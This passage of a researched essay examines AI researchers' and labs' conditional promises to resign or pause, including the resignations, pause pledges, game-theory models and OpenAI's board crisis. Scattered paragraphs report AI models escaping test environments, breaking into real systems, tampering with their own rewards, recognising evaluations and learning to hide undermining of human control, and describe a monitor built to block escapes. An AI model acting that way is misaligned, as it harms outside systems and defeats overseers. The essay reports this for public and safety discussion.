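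The executive's question led him to consider what principles a person in a race should follow. But he published his principles only after he had resigned, so they explain his decision but did not bind him to it. He left because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and saw no serious attempt to find an alternative to racing. He also disliked that the chief executive could still overrule the company's safety advisers.

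### Alex Turner and Google's military contract

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, started campaigning inside the company in early 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed at least two people. He had learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud to ask them to end this work, and none replied.

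Turner began his campaign over those sales, but he resigned over a different contract. In February the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner feared this would include autonomous weapons and mass profiling of citizens, and he tried to stop Google from agreeing.

Turner thought Google would hardly care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but that a few star researchers, or even one, might change its mind. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's letter asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. Turner also used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, but he did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead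 the review body.

In April Google signed a deal for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful government operations. Turner considered the restriction worthless and left.

He had been thinking about leaving since February, but he had not said publicly that he would quit over the deal. He said he was unemployed afterwards and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. His resignation did not change the contract, and he knew of only one other person who left over it, René Mayrhofer, a security director for Android.

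Turner's campaign probably had more effect while he was still at Google. The New York Times reported in March that Google employees' signatures on the legal brief had made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on the company, and Turner had recruited nearly half of the signatories from Google DeepMind.

Turner's account also includes a promise recorded in advance, a 2018 public pledge by Dean, Hassabis and Legg not to help anyone build, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Dean had in effect already agreed to quit if Google sold its AI to the military without limits. All three were still at Google when Turner published his account.

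The signatories can argue that a general-purpose model is not a weapon, and that a contract that fails to forbid a use does not commit Google to supporting it. Google had also withdrawn in February from a Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Turner replies that Google has given up the means of finding out what the Pentagon does with its models, so the signatories can no longer know whether they are keeping their word. The verdict on the pledge is "trigger disputed". Turner thinks an honest signatory should explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it, or quit. This is a fair standard, and the first two options would require very little sacrifice.

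### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years doing pretraining research at the two companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

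He was not reacting to any one decision. According to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they now recognise when somebody is testing them.

Coxon was also already familiar with the arguments. He had come across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, and a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). He worked at Anthropic for about four months, so he joined after the company had dropped its promise to pause training. If he had a private condition for leaving, the public learned of it only after he left.

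Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left two months short of that. He told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, although he still had equity in OpenAI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry, which is a larger sacrifice than moving to another lab.

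Five days later, the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread's views at 169 million, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had drawn. People in more senior positions had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and Fortune (2026) concluded that the difference this time was the warning's reach and the political mood.

Two senior colleagues who had not resigned, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed the central claim. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that the more senior employees are generally the most concerned. Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that such replies were more shocking than the resignation. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan under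 which Anthropic would keep building, according to paddo.

The effect of the attention is harder to judge. Coxon urged other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions" and argued that the world might eventually need a temporary ban on making models more capable, Calcalist reported. Another article in Fortune (2026) criticized posts like his for leaving the public anxious and unsure what to do. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models twelve weeks later, but by then it had also dealt with several security incidents, and no public evidence connects the pause to Coxon.

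### Evan Hubinger: "pauses done right"

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, helped draft the company's first scaling policy. In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published it, he argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that people who wanted a pause should campaign for such policies instead. He wrote that anyone who asks for a pause presumably has some idea of what should end it, so they should ask labs and governments to build that condition into the rules. He sympathised with those who wanted to stop AI for good but did not think this was realistic yet.

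Hubinger's plan relied on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers. He thought researchers could already measure this reliably with careful engineering. A safety evaluation measures whether the model would try, and nobody knew how to do that well.

While models were too weak to take over, labs could rely on capabilities evaluations. Their policies would leave an explicit gap for safety evaluations that researchers had yet to invent, and governments would turn the policies into law. Once a model might be capable of a takeover, its lab would have to understand it well enough to rule out hidden deception. A lab that couldn't would be "blocked on scaling" until it could, and would have to move its resources into the necessary research.

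In September 2026 Hubinger replied to Coxon's thread that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that there was still no plan for aligning superintelligence and that one was not clearly on the way, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

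The gap in the policies therefore remained, and seven months earlier Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause, the rule that was supposed to stop a lab from building past that gap. Commenters who returned to *RSPs are pauses done right* thought it had been too optimistic. One wrote that the essay had blurred voluntary policies with legal ones, and that the world had got only the voluntary ones, except perhaps for the European Union's code of practice. Another thought Hubinger should have said outright that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause alone.

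Hubinger answered that the essay had stressed regulation "about as strongly as is possible". He has a point, because government action was an early step in his plan, which he had presented as one way things could go well, not as a forecast. Still, he told readers in the title that they could support scaling policies and get a pause, and they did not get one.

Between the two statements, he became less worried about one risk. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he lowered his estimate of the risk that pretraining alone would produce a coherent misaligned model from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. His remaining worries were mostly about later stages of development.

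Hubinger did not explain in his September statement why he was staying. The best evidence of his reasons is *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, his announcement from January 2023. He wrote that "things are heating up" and that he wanted to be closer to the action. He conceded that Anthropic's work on capabilities "absolutely has negative externalities" because it increases competition between labs. But he was fairly pessimistic about AI, so he thought it often made sense to take risky bets, such as building the most advanced models to study their safety and influence other labs.

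Hubinger's reasons are respectable, but they would also make it hard for him ever to leave. If a researcher joins a lab because AI is becoming frightening, more frightening AI is a reason to stay. Only bad news about the lab itself, such as evidence that it ignores its safety researchers, would favour leaving. In 2023, Hubinger did not say that any such news would make him leave.

### Paul Christiano: from scaling policies to OpenAI's board

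Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later promoted scaling policies from outside the labs. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published in October 2023, he estimated that very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk from AI tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, so developers would either manage the danger or pause.

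He did not think voluntary policies were enough. A long, global, well-enforced pause that also covered computer chips would reduce the risk further, he wrote, but would be politically difficult and have major costs. He was less sure about pausing large training runs only in the West while chip production continued. AI might then advance faster once the pause ended, because more hardware would be available, and development might move to countries with laxer rules.

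In the same essay he wrote that if protective measures did not improve, the question would be "when rather than if" development should pause. He thought that in an ideal world the safest choice would have been to pause immediately, and that companies could justify continuing only because the risk was still low, and only if they had a good enough plan to detect and respond to rising risk. In an interview from the same period, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040.

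By September 2026 Christiano no longer thought the risk was low. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He thought that once AI could do all AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade had. Developers were also training AI agents to maximise reward, which might teach the agents to undermine human control and hide that they had done so. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make the risk acceptable.

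In November he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. It is unclear whether he had become more worried since September, because a person could reasonably describe a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the world as high.

In 2023 he had given two grounds for letting companies continue, that the risk was low and that the industry was on course to deal with it. If neither still held, his reasoning, applied strictly, would imply a pause. In his September statement he listed slowing development "as necessary" among the things labs could do, and wrote that an acceptable level of risk would need domestic and international coordination. He did not ask OpenAI to stop. But the 2023 essay was about what companies and governments should do, and he had not said what he would do himself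 if they failed.

He joined the board because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on its safety and security committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remained an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

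Some of Christiano's peers were dismayed. One resigned from Constellation, an AI safety group in which Christiano is influential, and wrote that Christiano's association with OpenAI in effect committed him not to discuss AI companies honestly. Others pointed out that he had softened his public writing because he was now a director. One person who accepted this still found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

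### Is it better to leave or to stay?

Saunders thinks leaving is the safest default once an employee can no longer uphold their own principles. His warning signs include managers who withhold information from the employee, bad decisions that nobody corrects, and leaders whom nobody holds accountable. Somebody who leaves stops contributing to work they think is dangerous, can usually speak more freely, and may be more believable. Axios noted that people commonly suspect labs of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, and Coxon could answer that suspicion by pointing to the shares he had given up.

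A commenter under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith's announcement of his move, suggested that a warning might carry more weight if it went against the speaker's financial interests. But the commenter concluded that it is better to have no stake at all, because listeners can't easily tell what is in a company's interest.

The argument for staying is that only employees can object in internal discussions. Saunders and his colleagues won a commitment from OpenAI by arguing for it in one such discussion, and no resignation would have had the same effect at that moment. But he reports that many or all of the people who spoke up have since left. Each may have had good reasons, but together their departures removed the staff most likely to defend the commitment.

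Outsiders can seldom check what researchers achieve by staying. Hubinger also led a team at Anthropic whose job included finding where the company might be making mistakes on safety. In *evhub's Shortform*, he asked the public for criticism and promised to read all of it, but he expected not to reply in case he revealed something private. That precaution is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the team has ever changed an important decision. One commenter doubted that the team would challenge the beliefs behind Anthropic's whole strategy. Another worried that workplaces influence people without their noticing, even when they are trying to do what is right.

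Hassabis has defended staying in similar terms. He told Mallaby that after failing to win a separate legal structure for DeepMind, he decided to build trust within Google, because somebody at the table can help decide what to do when a safety issue comes up. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon deal, which contained no binding concession to the employees who objected. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but Google's terms were already weak, and nobody outside Google could verify that he did.

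Christiano's position is easier to check than most. A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general authorizes his committee to halt a model's release, and a halted release would be hard to hide. One commenter on his statement welcomed this power but said that most of the danger comes from training and internal use.

Researchers can also speak out without leaving. Hubinger and Marks made their warnings while employed by Anthropic, and their jobs gave weight to what they said. Their warnings made Coxon's thread harder to dismiss, and his thread may have prompted them to speak. The prospect of resignations can also influence a lab, and Andrew Freedman thought it was one reason for OpenAI's pause. A lab can respond to that prospect only if it has some idea of what would make people leave, so researchers have a practical reason to tell it in advance.

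### Personal red lines

Saunders recommends that anyone in a race write down the conditions under which they would stop and a plan for doing so. The conditions might include a lead so large that there is no need to go faster, or a change in the competitors that made it less important to beat them. He thinks a lab could switch from building more capable models to making existing ones more reliable, and doesn't expect it to send everyone home.

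The blogger lovkush has similarly proposed that lab employees publish their personal red lines, meaning the things an AI or their employer could do that would make them leave. When he suggested this at a house party to an Anthropic researcher who works on capabilities, the researcher objected that it would become a "checkbox exercise", in which people copied a standard statement with no consequences.

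lovkush then suggested that employees publish a short statement every six months, saying that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of their work and had decided to stay or leave. People could copy this too, but he thought most would be unwilling to post it without having done the thinking. He also worried that people might publish red lines honestly and change their minds later. When he proposed a private conversation every six months instead, the researcher feared an inquisition but could not find a good reason to refuse. They parted without exchanging contact details. lovkush admits that his memory of the evening is shaky.

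He thinks employees who fear a catastrophe or who signed the staff petition of July 2026 have an especially strong duty to publish such statements. Others in the AI safety community suggest adding "yellow lines", at which a person would seriously reconsider their job, and spending much less than a lab salary so that they can afford to leave.

The researcher's objection is strongest against vague statements. "I would leave if Anthropic became reckless" commits nobody to anything, since each employee can decide what counts as reckless. "I would leave if Anthropic trained a model that had reached its own threshold for automated research without the safeguards it recommends" is harder to evade, though Anthropic would still judge whether the model had reached the threshold. A six-monthly statement avoids arguments about triggers because it is due on a set date, but readers wouldn't learn from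 it what would change the employee's mind. An employee could combine the two by publishing a few specific red lines and reporting every six months whether the lab had crossed any of them. If Turner's rule for the weapons pledge also applied, an employee who stayed after the lab crossed a red line would have to explain why or withdraw that line.

### How many had promised anything?

There is no public record of Kokotajlo, Leike, Turner or Coxon saying, before they left, what would make them leave. Hubinger and Christiano have not published a condition for leaving either, and neither had promised to give the warnings he gave in 2026. The verdict on all six is therefore "cannot be judged". This is not a criticism of the four who gave up jobs or money without having promised to.

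One commenter on Christiano's statement trusted him to resign from OpenAI's board and publicly explain why if he concluded that his role was no longer defensible. Christiano has not publicly promised to do this.

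## Promises to pause if every other lab does

A director like Christiano can resign without waiting for anyone else, but a lab head who stops training alone may hand the lead to a competitor. In 2026, the heads of the leading labs increasingly said they would slow down only if the others did too. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. By the end of July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed a request for the means to slow the whole industry.

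### Davos and the marches

In a discussion of AGI with Amodei on stage in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get AI right, but that this would require coordination (World Economic Forum transcript). Shortly before the trip, he said of the shortages of memory chips and other parts that were holding AI back, "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (Semafor, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

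Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years, and said he wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, pointed out that he could just slow down. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

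The advocacy group Stop The AI Race (2026) soon told its supporters that Amodei had said at Davos that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. In the transcript's exchange about slowing down, Amodei said only that he was confident the two of them could settle the matter once the chip sales ended.

The group had been asking Hassabis since September 2025 to commit to stopping if every other lab did, and in January he said he would support such a pause. On 21 March it marched from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then xAI's to make the same request of their chief executives, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. It wanted each of them to promise publicly to stop developing frontier models if every other lab in the world credibly did so, with independent auditors to check. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of protesters, while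 Stop The AI Race's event page recorded 189 attendees.

The writer Robin Sloan joined another march in July because he admired the "elegance" of this demand. He would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). A chief executive who agreed would give up nothing until every competitor had agreed too, but there is no public record of Altman, Musk or Amodei making the promise in that form.

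### Anthropic's offer in June

Anthropic came closest to making this promise on 4 June, in the paper on recursive self-improvement by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute. The company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a mechanism for a coordinated global pause.

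The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's two conditions for a pause, which are that several well-resourced labs in several countries stop together and that each can verify that the others have stopped. These conditions are easier to meet than the marchers' condition that "every other major lab" stop, but they still require at least one foreign government to admit inspectors or accept another way of checking.

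Retellings again made Anthropic's statement stronger. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) said that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) quotes the company as saying only that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause".

Critics also questioned the timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the company had an easier way to slow the frontier. The lab with the best model could refuse to use it for frontier research while giving everyone else access. Anthropic was doing the opposite, he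 wrote. Howard does not want to slow recursive self-improvement himself, so his objection is that Anthropic is being inconsistent. His scheme would let competitors overtake Anthropic, unless the next leader followed the same rule.

The verdict on the offer is "cannot be judged", because no group of labs has verifiably paused. In November, Amodei said that pausing AI development would be undesirable as well as infeasible, which makes it harder to predict what Anthropic would do if a group of labs did pause.

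### Why neither lab wants to go first

Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The scores below are invented, and only their ranking matters. Each cell lists Lab A's score first, then Lab B's.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two rival labs both slow down, they keep their positions and gain time to make their models safe. If both race, neither gets ahead and the danger grows. A lab that slows down alone loses customers, staff and influence over how others build AI.

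Lab A scores higher by racing, whatever Lab B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and score 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the labs' situation in July.

But a lab head who sincerely says "I would stop if they did" must have different scores in mind. In the table, a lab whose rival has slowed down still gains by racing. Suppose instead that racing alone scores only 2, because the lab fears it may lose control of what it builds. Slowing down is then the best response to a rival that slows down, and a lab's only reason to race is doubt that the other will slow down. If Lab A thinks Lab B will slow down with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing down is better when *p* is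 above one half.

In this second game, verification may be all the labs need, because it can raise *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, it helps only if a lab that catches its rival cheating can respond. If the scores in the table are monthly and the pause lasts twelve months, an honest lab earns 36 points. If a lab cheats from the start and its rival notices after *d* months and resumes racing, the cheater earns 4*d* + (12 − *d*) points, which is more than 36 only if *d* is greater than 8.

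A lab that really cheated would keep the lead it gained, so inspectors would need to be much faster than that. A lab could also cheat just before a fixed end date, when its rival would have no time to respond. This is a reason to end a pause when the labs meet a safety standard instead of on a set date.

Outsiders can't see how a lab head values the possible outcomes, so they can't tell from a promise to pause if others do whether the person means it or would cheat.

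### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

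The signers did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. They set no threshold for a slowdown and did not promise to do anything themselves, so signing was not a conditional promise. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

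Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day. He also reproduced Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening: 9.8 per cent at Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3 per cent at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind (199 of 10,219), or about 4 per cent across the three. The figures are rough, and the totals include people who do no research. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, among them Amodei, Clark and Kaplan from Anthropic, Pachocki from OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's list of key signatories did not include Altman or Hassabis, and he thought SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

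OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

The modest wording attracted signatories who disagreed about slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the labs must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed but promised to fight any permanent pause.

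Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and the engineers would look bad if they opened a joint statement by praising its benefits to commuters. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement was softer than the facts warranted, but thought that a blunter one would have lost too many signatures. He is probably right, but a signature on such a soft statement is weak evidence of what the person would later support.

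### What the labs did in August

The labs' promises were partly tested the following month. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training, and Altman said he expected other frontier labs to do the same.

Anthropic had just taken the opposite position in a 186-page risk report, published on 14 August, which argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the report's safeguards (Axios' *AI+* (2026)). On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had halted some work after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It had also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks.

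The company used the time to build a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

Anthropic also suspected that faulty training environments, in which a model can score well by cheating, had contributed to the incidents. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments of that kind. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations.

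The pause was probably under way when Anthropic said that it needed none, since it followed the incidents that the company reported on 30 July. But the risk report described the company's position on 15 July (Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*), and Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic could also say that halting certain environments is different from pausing its most capable models. Still, readers of the mid-August news would have concluded that one lab had paused and the other had not.

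Google, Meta and xAI had not promised to match OpenAI, and they seem to have carried on training. Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause, and there is no public record of the other three stopping any training that month. Google was reorganising its AI leadership to go faster, and Meta was releasing new open models.

Both labs paused mainly because their own models had attacked real systems, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. Roon, a well-known commentator who works at OpenAI, wondered on X whether the two pauses were a success for "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI's can't have been, because it stopped its models' riskier work right after the July incident, before the statement came out.

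The events of August are therefore weak evidence about mutual promises, but they do show that a lab can stop part of its training for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, so the table exaggerates the risk of a short, partial pause. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz thought the halt to Anthropic's training environments was plausibly a lot more expensive than the halt to its evaluations, but that neither lab had come close to a full pause. Anthropic released a new model around the time it disclosed the pause, and OpenAI released Astra days later, so neither lab had to deal with a competitor pulling ahead.

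Labs can also see little of what their rivals do. Anthropic disclosed in August that in April it had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of them as faulty and reinstated those only after fixing them. OpenAI could not have responded to the freeze at the time, because the public learned of it four months later.

### The clause on matching competitors

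Some people in AI safety argued in August that Anthropic's policy required it to follow OpenAI. They were referring to an appendix to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promises to match its competitors' "overall risk reduction posture" and to delay development and release until it does.

That promise applies only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic must also have strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

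Williams and Freund had noted that "highly capable" is a very high bar. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). The threshold is higher still, because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the pace of progress. So by Anthropic's own account, the first condition was not met. The second was doubtful too, since OpenAI had just admitted that its safeguards had fallen behind.

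A milder promise in the same appendix applies better to what happened in August. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but does not have to delay anything in the meantime. The monitor Anthropic built that month was arguably an effort of this kind.

Several people who raised the clause accepted that it did not strictly require a pause. They wanted Anthropic to announce one anyway, even for a week, to set a precedent that would make the next pause easier. Others suspected that OpenAI had paused only to repair its product, in which case Anthropic had little to match.

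The verdict on the clause is "cannot be judged" because its trigger had not occurred as of August. The first condition became harder to dismiss in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Under the second condition, the promise still does not apply if even one competitor is careless.

### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

A proposal from May 2026 would let researchers, rather than companies, decide whether to pause. Individual researchers would pledge to stop working on making models more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at all the frontier labs made the same pledge. During that time, they could take unpaid leave or do only safety research. A moratorium on "mirror life" inspired the proposal. In that case, biologists voluntarily gave up a line of research because they could not rule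 out a catastrophe.

The pledge would work like a crowdfunding campaign that charges its backers only if it reaches its target. Suppose that each of the seven labs in the proposal (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) employs 1,000 people to make models more capable, and that the pledge takes effect once 30 per cent of those people have signed at every lab. If 350 people sign at each of six labs and 250 sign at the seventh, nobody stops work, even though 2,350 people have pledged. If another 50 people then sign at the seventh lab, all 2,400 stop work at the same time.

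People who sign early don't risk walking out alone, and publishing each lab's total without naming the lab would show how much support there was even if the pledge never took effect. But the rule lets the least willing workforce block the pledge. "Pacing the Frontier" asked far less of people, and by Trask's figures only Anthropic would have passed even a 5 per cent threshold.

There are serious practical obstacles as well:

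- **Visas.** About two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied abroad. Those who hold H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.
- **Retaliation.** A company could dismiss people who refuse to work. Researchers at Chinese labs might also attract the attention of their government.
- **Secret verification.** The organisers must confirm that each signature comes from a real employee without letting the employer find out who signed. A message to a work address would prove employment, but the company may be able to read it. The proposal offered no method free of risk.

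The fear of being identified seems real. On the first day of "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*), although it contained no request to stop work and two of the signatories' employers endorsed it.

A walkout would also achieve less with each month of delay, because AI is taking over more of the research. The proposal's author could not lead the project and offered the idea to anyone who wanted it. There is no public record that anyone had opened such a pledge by early December 2026.

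### Can the condition ever be met?

Sceptics say that promising to stop if everybody stops lets a lab sound responsible without giving anything up. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* complained that such calls make the labs "look like champions of safety" without requiring much initiative.

A pause that needs every lab to join may be unlikely even if each lab would probably agree. If seven labs each have an 80 per cent chance of joining, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them join is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 per cent. In practice, each lab's decision would affect the others', so agreement could spread or collapse quickly. The US government, which would have to help organise a pause, has refused to consider one.

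People who promise to pause only if every other lab does argue that pausing alone achieves little. That depends on the purpose of the pause. OpenAI's pause in August seems to have made its own models safer and needed nobody's permission, but it did not slow Google or Meta. If the aim is to give governments and researchers more time before AI automates its own development, pausing alone mostly changes which lab reaches that point first.

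The reply is therefore a good reason for not stopping all frontier work alone, but it doesn't justify insisting that every lab join. With three participants instead of seven, the same arithmetic gives a 51 per cent chance of agreement. If everyone else is three months behind, the three leaders could stop for about that long before losing their lead. Ball suggested starting with only the United States and China, whose agreement would bring in many other countries. Amodei's plan to withhold chips would also reduce the number of labs that must agree.

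People who promise to pause only if others do can at least be judged on whether they help bring about a joint pause. Hassabis has proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic has drafted a law that would let the government halt training runs, and OpenAI has proposed limits on capability for all labs. Each of these proposals does more to bring about a joint pause than repeated statements that a pause would be welcome. But OpenAI has also tried to weaken state proposals for mandatory audits, which makes its own condition harder to meet.

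### What labs could check by December 2026

In August Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing the industry, to be set up as soon as possible. The lawsuit that accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down shows why legality is the first requirement. Some of what verification would require existed by December.

METR had used Anthropic's internal data to measure how fast the company was improving its models, which is much of what a rival would want to know before it slowed down too. Amodei had promised independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees. OpenAI had published its own perplexity figures and suggested that all labs track theirs. If several labs published comparable scores, a sudden jump in one lab's scores might reveal that it was still training in secret, but only if that lab reported honestly or released the model.

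All of this relied on American companies volunteering their data. Anthropic's offer in June depended on being able to confirm that a lab in another country had stopped training, and nobody had publicly demonstrated a way to do that.

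## What weakened the ability and the will to act

Ways of checking on rivals help only if someone inside each lab is both able and willing to stop the work. A director may want a halt but be unable to enforce it, and a chief executive who could enforce one may not want to. The evidence about ability is better, because people have tried to use their power and outsiders could see what happened. The evidence about will is mostly indirect, since nobody can observe what a person would have done with less money at stake.

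### The test of a board's power

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the formal power to do so, because the non-profit's board controlled the company, investors had no vote on the board, and the bylaws let a majority act without notice. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

The directors who removed Altman are not known to have been enforcing a conditional promise. Helen Toner, one of the four, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). She described a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". Ilya Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and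 had prepared a document of evidence for the board, which he had earlier said was 52 pages long (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. A law firm's review had concluded in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal.

Employees and investors undid the directors' decision to fire Altman. By 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors did. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was ready to hire Altman and the colleagues who followed him, so employees could make the threat without much fear of unemployment. The crisis also endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too, and testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

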